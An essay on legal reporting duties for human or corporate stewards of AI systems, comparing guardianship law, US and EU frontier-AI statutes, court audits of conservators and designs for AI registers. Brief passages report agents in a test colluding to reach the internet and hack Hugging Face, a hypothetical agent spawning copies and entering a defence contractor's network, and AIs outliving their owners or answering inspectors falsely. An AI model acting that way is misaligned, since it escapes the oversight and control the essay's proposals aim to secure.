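# Reporting Duties for the Steward of an AI System, and How a Government Could Verify the Reports

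## What a steward of an AI system is, and which reporting laws exist

A steward of an AI system is a person or body that the law holds answerable for the system, much as a guardian answers for a ward. The steward tracks what the system does, what it can do, and how people build and change it, and reports this to a public authority. The idea has become more urgent with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and can, for instance, trade shares from an account they control. Several companies and individuals may be behind such an agent, and without a steward who has to explain what went wrong, none of them would clearly have that duty.

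Most legal systems, including those of the United States, Europe and Canada, distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. An object cannot owe a report, so a reporting duty must fall on a human being or an organisation. The law already has two models for that role, the owner and the guardian.

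### Owners and guardians

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of an owner and a guardian. It describes ownership as mainly a bundle of rights over a thing, usually including the right to sell, alter or destroy it. An owned AI remains property, and others hold its owner responsible. A guardian, by contrast, owes a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act for someone else's benefit. The guardian manages the ward's affairs and is its point of contact with the law. The paper compares this to a board of directors, which owes its duty to the corporation, and to the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017.

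An owner may keep quiet about property unless a statute says otherwise, while a guardian has to account for their conduct from the outset, as courts already require of the guardians of people. But guardianship brings two complications. A ward is a subject, so on Leibo and colleagues' view the arrangement gives the AI a limited form of personhood. And a guardian in the strict sense is loyal to the ward, whereas a government collects reports to protect everybody else. A guardian who discovers a fault that might get the AI shut down would therefore have a respectable reason to say nothing.

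The first complication may be avoidable. Alexander and colleagues point out that in the river cases the legal person is, strictly speaking, an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, while the river remains an object. A steward could be set up the same way, so that it has a guardian's duty to account and the AI has no legal status. To resolve the second complication, the statute would have to put the duty to the public first.

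### The steward who did not foresee, and the AI without a steward

Leibo and colleagues think it will not be enough for a government to require every AI to have a responsible owner or guardian. Suppose an agent breaks a contract and costs someone money. The injured party cannot sue the AI, and the owner or guardian may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the decision. In that case, the owner keeps the agent's profits while other people bear the risk. As a partial remedy, they suggest a "digital peculium", which is capital or insurance registered in advance to cover damage an agent may do. The name comes from the fund that a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave's business dealings.

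This is a serious objection to guardianship as a way of compensating victims, but it has less force against a duty to report. A reporting duty can depend on what someone has learned, rather than on what they should have foreseen, as negligence does. Under New York's RAISE Act, one of the new laws on AI developers, the reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). So a steward can have a duty to report an act even if it owes no damages because it couldn't have foreseen the act. The danger with such a duty is that a steward may deliberately avoid learning about incidents.

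The other, more fundamental objection is that an AI may have no identifiable guardian. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. People may also deliberately hide their control of an AI behind shell companies or decentralised networks. Leibo and colleagues call an AI whose guardian has vanished an "orphan", and expect such cases to be common. Not all of them would involve crime or spam. People might come to trust a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute and keep using it long after its owner is gone. Their reliance on it could be harmless at first but become harmful when the AI or the world around it changes.

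Reporting fails completely for an orphan AI, because nobody is left to file. Leibo and colleagues conclude that the law will need a default personhood status for the AI itself, and they base this on maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a judgment when its owners are abroad or unknown, which they read as treating the ship as a person. Alexander and colleagues read the same doctrine differently. When the United States brought a case against 422 casks of wine in 1828, the form of the suit gave the court authority over property whose owner was absent, and no court thought the casks bore responsibility. This second reading seems the better one for this purpose. If it is right, a government could seize an orphan AI's funds or servers without making it a person, and a statute could let a court appoint a new steward. The government would still need to learn that the old steward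 has gone, which requires a register of stewards and some regular sign that the people on it are still active.

### A company that an AI directs

Companies are an obvious candidate for steward because they outlive their founders. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) proposes using two companies. An AI runs the day-to-day business of an operating company. The AI has no legal status of its own, so it acts through the operating company, which can sign contracts and hold assets. A holding company owns the operating company, acts as its formal director and bears ultimate liability. A natural person with fiduciary duties controls the holding company, which can veto decisions and shut the operation down.

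The reporting terms are unusually specific. The operating company would publish its activities and financial flows every quarter, document significant decisions and the reasons for them, and have an outside audit every year. Cryptographically secured logs would record the inputs, reasoning and actions behind those decisions. Certain events, such as a breach of criminal law or a security failure that compromises customers' data, would immediately suspend the AI's autonomy. Brensing describes a pilot in Cyprus as under development, so there are no results yet.

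Critics often complain that such structures shield the humans behind them. Brensing answers that courts can pierce the corporate veil, that is, hold owners liable when they use a company to dodge their obligations, and that an injured party at least gets a defendant who is easy to find. Those are fair points, though piercing the veil requires a lawsuit and proof of abuse. For reporting, a plainer weakness is that the companies write most of these duties into their own articles of association, and a breach would mainly hurt their reputation. Half the net profits would also go to research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the recognition of artificial entities, so the party that reports on the experiment has an interest in its success. A government that liked the design would want to put the duties into a statute and receive the reports itself.

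Some American legislators want to rule out legal status for AI altogether. Alexander and Caviola (2026) count bills to this effect in 12 states since 2022; Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. The early bills dealt mostly with rivers and animals and mentioned AI in passing. Newer bills target AI directly. Those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for a harm. Supporters can point to real risks, such as companies shifting blame onto a machine or AI agents using property rights to gather wealth and power. Alexander and Caviola acknowledge these risks but call the bans premature, partly because an agent with assets to lose might have a reason to obey the law.

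The four enacted laws have little immediate effect because AI systems already had no rights in those jurisdictions, so the laws mainly stop judges from recognising any. A stewardship statute could coexist with them as long as every duty rests on a human or a company. Fuller guardianship, which treats the AI as a limited person, could not easily coexist with them. Alexander and Caviola note that the laws leave open whether a non-person may run a corporation, so it is unclear whether the two-company design would be compatible.

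### Four laws on frontier developers

AI guardianship is a proposal that no government has enacted. The closest legal duties fall on frontier developers, which are companies that train models using more than a set amount of computation. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws imposing these duties, but only California's and the EU's were in effect at the start of December 2026.

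California was the first state to pass such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to CalMatters, large developers must publish a safety framework and send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage,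 in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. The final version brought the thresholds into line with California's. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which can also write further reporting rules. Large developers must send the office summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, and any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The law firm Wiley Rein considers that deadline markedly different from California's.

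Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Most of its obligations again fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The disclosure and whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties to keep a safety framework and undergo audits on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must send risk summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They must report incidents to both that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

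Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's 2024 AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can be used for a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Its provider must notify the European Commission and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" uses of AI, whoever built the model. Brensing expects an AI-directed company to be classed as high-risk, which would bring documentation and human oversight duties.

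The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to amount to a de facto national standard. All three place their reporting duties on frontier developers, the companies that train very large models. A firm that gives someone else's model a bank account and puts it to work does not become a frontier developer by doing so, and it owes these state offices no report about what its agent does. A company is both frontier developer and steward only when it runs its own agents.

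### Whether federal law displaces the state laws

As of 29 November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. The US Constitution lets Congress override state law, and a court can also strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal one. So far, attempts to override state AI laws have come from the executive branch, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither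 the president nor the commission has this power.

Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that creating a task force does not itself displace any state law. The Commerce Department has to refer a law to the task force, and the Justice Department then has to challenge it in court. Pressure from a lawsuit can still lead a state to change its law without a judgment. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's act, and the Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a less demanding replacement. The original act was not a frontier-developer law, and the episode set no precedent for or against the three laws that are.

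The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress dated 23 July 2026, would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas, which are the core of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 19 November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, called instead for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast describes the bill as being revised toward floor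 preemption.

A floor would require someone to decide which law is more protective, which is not always obvious. A 72-hour deadline is more protective than a 15-day one, but a short deadline for a narrow class of incidents is hard to rank against a long deadline for a wide class. Another clause of the bill, which would preserve state rules for deployers and users of AI, may matter more for a future stewardship law. A state that placed reporting duties on whoever runs an AI system, rather than on whoever trained it, would have a fair argument that section 9(b) does not apply to those duties.

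### What the reports cover, and two ways they can fail

A steward's reports cover the AI's actions, development and capabilities. Actions are what the system did, such as the payments it made or the computers it entered. Development includes training, later changes and use inside the organisation that built the system. Capabilities are what it could do if someone asked or if it tried. The frontier laws address all three, but they cover actions only narrowly. For example, New York's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model only where it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that escaped its operator's control and emptied a bank account, but caused no death or injury, would not meet that part of the definition.

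A report on any of these subjects can be inaccurate or incomplete. It is accurate if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything the steward had to report. For example, suppose a wholesaler's purchasing agent made three payments above its spending limit in March. If the steward's report lists only two of them, with the right dates and amounts, it is accurate but incomplete. A report that listed all three but misstated one amount would be complete but inaccurate.

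The two faults need different checks. To test accuracy, an inspector picks an entry in the report and looks for the bank record behind it. This check cannot find the third payment, because the report doesn't list it. To find it, the inspector has to start from the bank's records and work back to the report, which means obtaining records that the steward did not select. A government can also make the steward sign a statement that the list is complete. Leaving out a payment then also makes that statement false, so the omission is easier to punish, although it is still just as hard to detect.

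New York's law already treats making a false or misleading statement about the safety framework and failing to report an incident as separate violations for large developers, according to Wiley Rein. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. According to the paper, California's remaining work a year after SB 53 passed includes getting enough information about serious incidents to the government.

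## How courts supervise the guardians of people

American courts have appointed guardians for adults since the colonial era, according to the law professors Cahn, Diller and Smith in Bloomberg Law. These guardians act for someone else, report regularly and answer to a judge who can dismiss them, so their role is close to the one a steward would have. The system has often failed, and several public bodies have counted the failures.

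The main model is the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts legislation for states to adopt, approved it in 2017. Maine and Washington are among the states with their own versions. Under the act, a guardian makes personal decisions for an adult, such as where to live and what medical care to accept, while a conservator manages the adult's money. Texas calls both of them guardians, one "of the person" and the other "of the estate".

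### From the first plan to removal

The cycle starts with a plan, which a guardian must file within 90 days after appointment under Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1259* (2019), a bill to adopt the act in that state. The plan sets out the adult's living arrangements and services, how often the guardian will visit, the goals for the adult and what the guardian will charge. The adult and other people named by the court receive a copy and may object, and the court must wait 30 days before approving the plan.

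Under the uniform act, a conservator has 60 days to file a financial plan and an inventory of the adult's property, income and debts, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Detecting Exploitation by Conservators* (2018). Later accounts start from the inventory, so an investment account that the conservator leaves out of it may never appear in them.

The guardian then files an annual report on the person. The Maine Legislature's *Guardian's report; monitoring of guardianship* lists fifteen items for it, including the adult's condition, the dates of the guardian's visits and the actions the guardian took on the adult's behalf. The guardian must also attach the latest plan and explain any departure from it. Several items concern conflicts of interest, including a required disclosure of anything of more than trivial value that the guardian or a close relative received from someone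 who provides goods or services to the adult.

Under the Washington bill, a guardian must report some events without waiting for the annual report. The guardian has five business days to tell the people on the court's list that the adult has moved, entered hospital with a life-threatening condition or died, and 30 days to notify the court of a substantial change in the adult's condition.

On the form that the Washington County Circuit Court in Oregon uses for this report, guardians declare under penalty of perjury that they believe their statement to be true. A guardian who has handed decisions to a cousin and answers "None" to the question about delegated powers risks prosecution, but one who leaves out something the form doesn't cover has made no false statement. Below the signatures is a notice explaining how anyone interested in the person's welfare can contact the court with concerns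 about the report or the guardian.

The conservator's annual account lists property, receipts, payments and debts. The Maine Legislature's *Conservator's report and accounting; monitoring* also requires the conservator to attach recent bank and investment statements where feasible, so the court can check the figures against them. If a bank account started the year with $40,000, took in $24,000 and paid out $30,000, it should hold $34,000. If the bank statement shows $31,000, the conservator needs to explain the $3,000 difference. But the conservator chooses which statements to attach, so this check cannot reveal a bank account that the conservator has concealed.

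The court then has to review each report, at least once a year in Maine. It asks whether the report contains enough to show that the guardian or conservator has done their duty, whether the arrangement should continue and whether the fees are reasonable. If it has doubts, it can demand more information, send someone to investigate or hold a hearing.

In Washington, a conservator must ask the court to approve each report. Once the court approves a report, the law presumes it accurate on any matter it adequately discloses, until someone proves otherwise. The approval also renews the conservator's "letters of office", the certificate of their authority to act. The new letters expire within 180 days after the next report is due, so a conservator who stops filing eventually loses that authority without anyone having to sue. The weak point is that the statute makes any requirement to set up a monitoring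 programme "subject to appropriation", so it depends on money that legislators may not provide.

As a final sanction, a court may remove a guardian for failing to perform their duties, or for other good cause, and appoint a successor. Under the Washington bill, the court must hold a hearing if the adult, or anyone interested in the adult's welfare, gives it reasonable grounds to think removal may be appropriate. A guardian's resignation takes effect only when the court approves it, and a guardian who has resigned or lost the post must still account for what they did in it.

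### Bonds, auditors and visitors

A bond gives a court partial protection against a conservator who files false accounts. The conservator finds a surety, usually a company, that promises to cover losses if the conservator breaches their duties. The Washington bill sets the amount at the value of the estate plus the income expected before the next report, minus any property that the conservator cannot sell or withdraw without a court order. If a $300,000 estate includes a $200,000 house that the conservator cannot sell without an order, and $20,000 of income is expected, the bond would be $120,000. The bond resembles the digital peculium that Leibo and colleagues propose for AI agents. Both pay for a loss only after someone has discovered it.

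Whether a court discovers problems depends on who reads the accounts and how closely. The National Center for State Courts distinguishes three levels of scrutiny. A review checks only whether the documents arrived on time. An examination is a quick look at whether they seem complete, accurate and reasonable. In an audit, a trained accountant reconciles the account with statements and invoices from third parties. The statutes do not distinguish between these levels, and few courts employ specialists. A clerk with no accounting background may read the accounts. Some courts treat a case as closed once they have appointed the conservator. Judges may also be ill-equipped. Cahn and colleagues note that some probate judges have no legal training or run a private law practice on the side.

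A court visitor checks the report on the person more directly. The court appoints the visitor to investigate, or, in the words of the *2017 Legislative Summary* (2017), to be its "eyes and ears". If a guardian writes that the adult eats well and sees friends every week, the visitor can look in the refrigerator and ask the adult when the friends last came. Neither check depends on the guardian's honesty. Under the Maine Legislature's version of the act, a visitor must interview an adult in person before the court appoints a conservator, unless the adult has a lawyer. Once a guardian or conservator is in office, the court may send a visitor but doesn't have to. California goes further by having court investigators examine accounts and visit the person.

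### How often supervision fails

Nobody knows how many American guardians abuse their position. For its report *Elder Abuse* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked court officials in six states about the extent of abuse, and none could provide reliable figures. An earlier investigation, summarised in GAO's *Incapacitated Adults*, found hundreds of allegations from 1990 to 2010. In the 20 cases it examined, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. Those cases show that serious theft can happen under court supervision, but they were selected from the worst, so they cannot show how common abuse is.

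Texas has better data on whether guardians file at all, because state employees go through the courts' files county by county. The Texas Office of Court Administration's *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) covers 7,590 cases, of which the reviewers recommended closing 2,921. Of the remaining 4,669 active cases, 34% were out of compliance with the filing rules. The annual report on the person was missing in 23% of cases, the annual account in 40% and the inventory in 41%. The last two shares are higher than the overall 34%, presumably because only guardians who manage property have to file accounts and inventories. The reviewers also found that 474 of the wards had died.

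These numbers do not represent Texas as a whole, because most of the files came from 22 counties that the office revisited after they had done worst in earlier reviews. Compliance scores there had risen by an average of 11%, which the office credits to its programme. Part of the rise may be chance, since counties picked for unusually bad results tend to look better the second time. In fiscal year 2020 the Texas Office of Court Administration found 61% of cases out of compliance across 26 counties, and its earlier pilot found 43% in eight counties. These rates come from different sets of counties, so they do not show a trend. The noncompliance rate was lower, at 25%, among the active cases that the office reviewed for the first time in fiscal year 2025.

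The reviewers have also had problems. The Texas State Auditor's Office found in *The Guardianship Program at the Office of Court Administration* (2024) that 9 of 55 sampled active guardianships were missing from the state's register. The programme had reported 387 cases of possible abuse, fraud or other concerns to the courts over two years, but it had not returned to any of the 240 counties it had reviewed to see what the courts had done. It had carried out one in-depth financial review since fiscal year 2020. It now revisits counties and asks them to report their own progress after 180 days. When it asked seven counties, two did not reply, and the rest reported acting on 94% of its recommendations to close cases. The counties supplied that figure themselves, so it deserves some caution.

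A complete file can still contain a false account, and Minnesota has audited conservators' accounts to find false ones. In 2005, a county court there found that a professional conservator was exploiting her clients. She was doing the same in two other counties, and she continued there after losing her cases in the first because the courts had no reliable way to warn one another. The state then moved all conservators to a single online accounting system and set up a central audit team. Boyko, the team's manager, describes its work in *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*. Ten auditors, three of them part-time, reconciled accounts with bank statements, cancelled cheques, invoices and tax returns. An audit took eight hours on average, but a complicated one could take more than forty.

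From January to October 2016, 17% of the audited accounts had no problems and 48% had minor ones, such as expenses in the wrong category. Another 23% needed several corrections but showed no sign of loss. The remaining 12% raised serious concerns, including missing money, loans from the protected person and spending that did not benefit that person. One elderly man in a nursing home had apparently paid for nail salons and women's clothing. Some conservators had left investment accounts out of their reports. Others had forged invoices, including one for a prepaid burial account that did not exist. A reviewer who read only the reports would probably have missed most of these problems.

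The 12% cannot be generalized to all conservators, because the team concentrated on first accounts and on those that local courts had referred to it. Some of the serious findings may also have reflected confusion rather than theft. In fiscal year 2025, Texas reviewed 913 files for the first time and recorded nine concerns about well-being and no suspected fraud. The two groups differ, since many Texas wards have no estate to steal from, but checking whether documents are present still seems a poor way to find theft.

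Boyko reports that some conservators repaid money after receiving an audit letter. In a case covered by the Star Tribune, auditors noticed that spending from a brain-injured man's account had risen 58% in a year. The court replaced his daughter as conservator and ordered her to repay $24,746, and she later received two years' probation for financial exploitation. The Minnesota Judicial Branch has kept its approach with some adjustments, and now audits every first annual account and, at regular intervals, later ones above $10,000. A separate programme reviews the smaller ones.

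### Software that flags suspicious accounts

Software could help courts decide which accounts deserve an auditor's eight hours. Minnesota's system has automatic "red flags", and the National Center for State Courts used a year of the state's audit data to develop ten risk indicators for accounts likely to raise serious concerns. Using audit results matters because, the centre found, courts elsewhere usually relied on anecdotal warning signs such as unpaid bills and cash withdrawals, which often reflect poor bookkeeping rather than exploitation.

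Nevada has gone further, with a portal that uses AI to look for signs of fraud and alert the court. The National Center for State Courts' *Strengthening guardianship monitoring with AI* reports that an assessment had found some courts tracking cases on sticky notes. The portal, which was due to roll out in October 2025, also connects to bank accounts through Plaid, a service that passes on account data. The bank connection could matter more than the AI, because a conservator cannot alter a statement or leave out a page when transactions come straight from the bank. The court would still not see an account that nobody has linked. Feedback from user groups was favourable, but the centre gives no figures on how many frauds the portal catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

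### What carries over to an AI

Several of these rules would suit a steward with little change. A steward could file a plan stating what the AI is for, how much it may spend and which computer systems it may use, and then report every departure from it. Such a plan matters even more for an AI than for a person, because unnecessary purchases are harder to recognize. Few people could say whether a purchasing agent needed forty cloud-computing accounts, while anyone can see that a nursing-home resident has little use for nail salons. The rule on gifts and business ties would also transfer well, for example to a steward who takes a commission from its agent's suppliers.

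Authority that expires is perhaps the most useful idea. If an AI's permission to operate lapsed unless the government had approved a recent report, the government would learn on a fixed date that a steward had died or disappeared. The lapse would have practical force if banks and cloud providers had to check for a valid certificate before serving an AI agent, though it would not by itself switch off the software. The case of Minnesota's rogue conservator also suggests that when a government removes a steward from one AI, it should immediately look at every other AI in that steward's care.

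The presumption that an approved report is accurate is riskier to copy. It reassures honest conservators, and a court that has audited the account is justified in granting it. But a government that approved AI reports without reading them would give stewards legal protection merely for filing them. It would be safer to limit the presumption to matters that an auditor has tested.

Large companies may fail less often than the Texas guardians did, because they have lawyers and compliance staff to track deadlines. According to the Southeast Texas Record's *Texas Judicial Council admits widespread non-compliance by guardians of senior citizens*, the guardian was a relative or friend of the ward in the vast majority of non-compliant cases. Someone who runs an AI agent from home would be in much the same position. A stewardship law that covered such people would need simple forms, reminders and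 probably a helpline, as Minnesota provides for its conservators.

The volume of transactions is a greater difficulty. Suppose a Minnesota audit covers 500 transactions in eight hours, and a purchasing agent makes 500 transactions a day. At that pace, auditing one year of the agent's work would take 2,920 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one auditor's time. Software would have to check the transactions first, and auditors could test only a sample. An annual cycle is also too slow for a system that can empty an account in minutes. Supervision would have to rely more on short deadlines for reporting particular events, like the five-day rule for a ward's move or death.

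Guardianship is also designed for a ward who is one person in one place. Even with such wards, Texas had hundreds of guardianship files for people who had died. An AI can run as a thousand copies with different instructions and tools, and its developer can replace the underlying model without changing the AI's name. A visitor who inspected one copy would learn little about the others, and the steward could have prepared that copy for the visit.

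The visitor's interview is the hardest check to reproduce for an AI. It works because the ward has memories and opinions that the guardian does not fully control. A steward could retrain the AI, rewrite its instructions or delete its records before the interview, and the AI might give false answers even without interference. Interviewing the AI might still produce leads, but an inspector would have to confirm them with other evidence.

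Some of that evidence could come from people who deal with the AI. Relatives who receive a copy of a guardian's report can notice that it omits a savings account. Similarly, an AI's customers and suppliers, and people whose data it handles, may know about a payment or a mistake that the steward left out. They would need to know who the steward is and where to complain, much as the notice on the Oregon form tells anyone with concerns how to reach the court.

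## Setting up the register: which AI, who signs, who may read

A government can notice a missing report only if it knows who should have sent one. Texas had this problem with guardianships, some of which did not appear in the state's register. Courts at least know what to count, because each ward is one person, but a government has to decide what counts as one AI before it can register AI systems.

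### What counts as one AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how hard it can be to identify the AI behind an action. An AI agent offers to speed up someone's home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to examine the router and nearby access points. Three months later the FBI visits, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's wireless network. An agent with a particular build number authorised the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and the small agents no longer exist. It is unclear how many AIs took part, let alone which of them did it.

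Suppose the wholesaler from the earlier example makes a thousand copies of its purchasing agent so that each can bargain with a different supplier. The agent runs on a model that the wholesaler rents from a developer, and it uses another company's model to read invoices. The government could ask for a register entry for each model, each version of a model, each running copy or each agent.

One entry per model would keep the register short, because the developer would file only once, however many copies the wholesaler ran. But a hospital and a fraudster might rent the same model, and the entry would not show an inspector who was using it or for what.

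With an entry for each version, an inspector could also see when a model changed. If purchasing agents everywhere started to exceed their spending limits in March, the inspector could check whether the developer had updated the model that month. Somebody has to decide how large a change counts as a new version, and New York leaves much of that decision to the developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, each large developer explains in its safety framework how it decides that a modified model requires new disclosures.

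If each running copy had to be registered, the wholesaler would file a thousand entries on Monday morning and cancel most of them by the evening. The entries would be nearly identical, and an inspector who read them one at a time would miss what the copies do together. For example, a thousand copies that each keep to a limit of $500 a day can together spend $500,000 a day.

An entry for the agent as a whole would cover every copy and both models, and it could set one spending limit for all of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent broadly enough for this, since its definition includes copies that an agent makes of itself and systems of several agents acting together. The whole agent seems the best unit for a steward's reports because it matches what the steward controls. But a flaw in one model version may affect thousands of agents run by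 different companies, and the government would need some way to find them all.

A register of agents in commercial use would also miss models that a developer is still testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026).

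A sensible register would have two linked parts. Developers would register each model version, including versions they use only in-house, and stewards would register each agent and list the versions it runs on. The steward would number the individual copies in its own logs, and the register would record only the maximum number that may run at once. This would still not capture a group of agents that belong to different stewards and cooperate for twenty minutes, as in the internet story. At most, an investigator could use the register to trace each agent to its steward.

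Arbel and colleagues call that link "thin" identification: someone can trace an AI's act to a human being. The more ambitious "thick" identification sorts AIs into separate, lasting actors with stable goals, so that the law can penalise the AI itself. They think the law needs both, because the human may be dead, penniless or unable to foresee what the agent will do. They compare a purely thin system to one that could hold Wal-Mart liable for an employee's crime but never the employee. Their argument is about deterrence, though, and thin identification is enough for reporting because a human or a company has to file the report anyway.

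Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. Each of its official acts must carry a digital certificate unique to that company, or the act does not legally count as the company's. This would work well for a purchase, because the seller can refuse to deal with an agent that shows no certificate. It would work less well for a break-in, because an intruder does not need the victim's agreement and would leave the certificate off. They also suggest imposing requirements at chokepoints such as access to computing power, which would make it harder for a rogue agent to find hardware.

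### Registration as the basis for enforcement

The law professor Gillian Hadfield makes the fullest case for registering models in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). Hadfield observes that governments usually register things before they regulate them. Cars have identification numbers, pesticide makers register their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, and companies register share offerings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hadfield borrows the term "legibility" for the knowledge this gives a government of what exists and who is responsible for it.

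Frontier models are unusually hard for outsiders to examine. Researchers can buy a car and take it apart, but they cannot reproduce the largest models in their own laboratories, and trade secrecy covers how developers build them. In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models with a national registry before deploying them. Each developer would disclose the model's size, the computation and data used to build it, the tests it had run and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. Registration would not require passing any test or meeting any standard. The initial threshold was just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it because it was the limit of what governments knew, not because they thought models became dangerous at that size.

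The most useful part of the proposed stewardship law would penalize commercial customers for using a model without checking its registration, much as employers are penalized for failing to check that a new employee may work in the country. Developers would then have a commercial reason to register, and the government would not have to find every offender itself. Suspending a registration could also quickly stop the use of a dangerous model, because customers' software could check the registration each time it called the model.

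This "off-switch" has limits. A developer that uses its own model in-house has no customer to check on it, and a business that has downloaded a model can run it without contacting a seller. Hadfield treats the scope of the check in such cases as an open design question. Suspending a model would also cut off every hospital and school that relied on it, so officials might hesitate. If each agent had a separate entry, a government could suspend the wholesaler's purchasing agent without cutting off the hospital.

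Blycha and colleagues design a register for agents. Their scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, treats an AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons, which fits the view that AI has no legal status of its own. Existing technical systems can confirm that an agent exists and that someone gave it access to a computer, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to send it. The scheme's software would check each act against machine-readable legal terms as the agent performs it, and revoking the agent's authority would serve as a legal kill switch.

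The scheme is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues list its empirical validation among the open questions. They also believe that people in most organisations now use AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. A company would therefore have to search its own systems for unknown agents before it could truthfully call any register of its agents complete.

### New York's register

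Hadfield noted that the United States had no AI-specific registration scheme, though China had schemes for algorithms and chatbots. New York has since created one. Governor Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). DIGIT receives reports under the RAISE Act, and the Act's final version also added the duty to register, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

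DIGIT is starting small. Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, previously headed compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The governor announced the appointment on 21 September. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The attorney general's new unit, which will take violators to court, was still hiring in mid-November.

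The statute bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current "disclosure statement". The developer must give its trading names, main address, New York offices and three contacts for officials. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more, and often there will be none, but federal securities law already requires holders of more than 5% of a listed company to identify themselves. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner.

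New York registers companies but does not specifically require them to list their models. DIGIT could ask for a list, because the statement companies file must contain whatever information DIGIT requires. Smaller frontier developers do not have to register but must still report critical safety incidents, so DIGIT will have no list to check their reports against.

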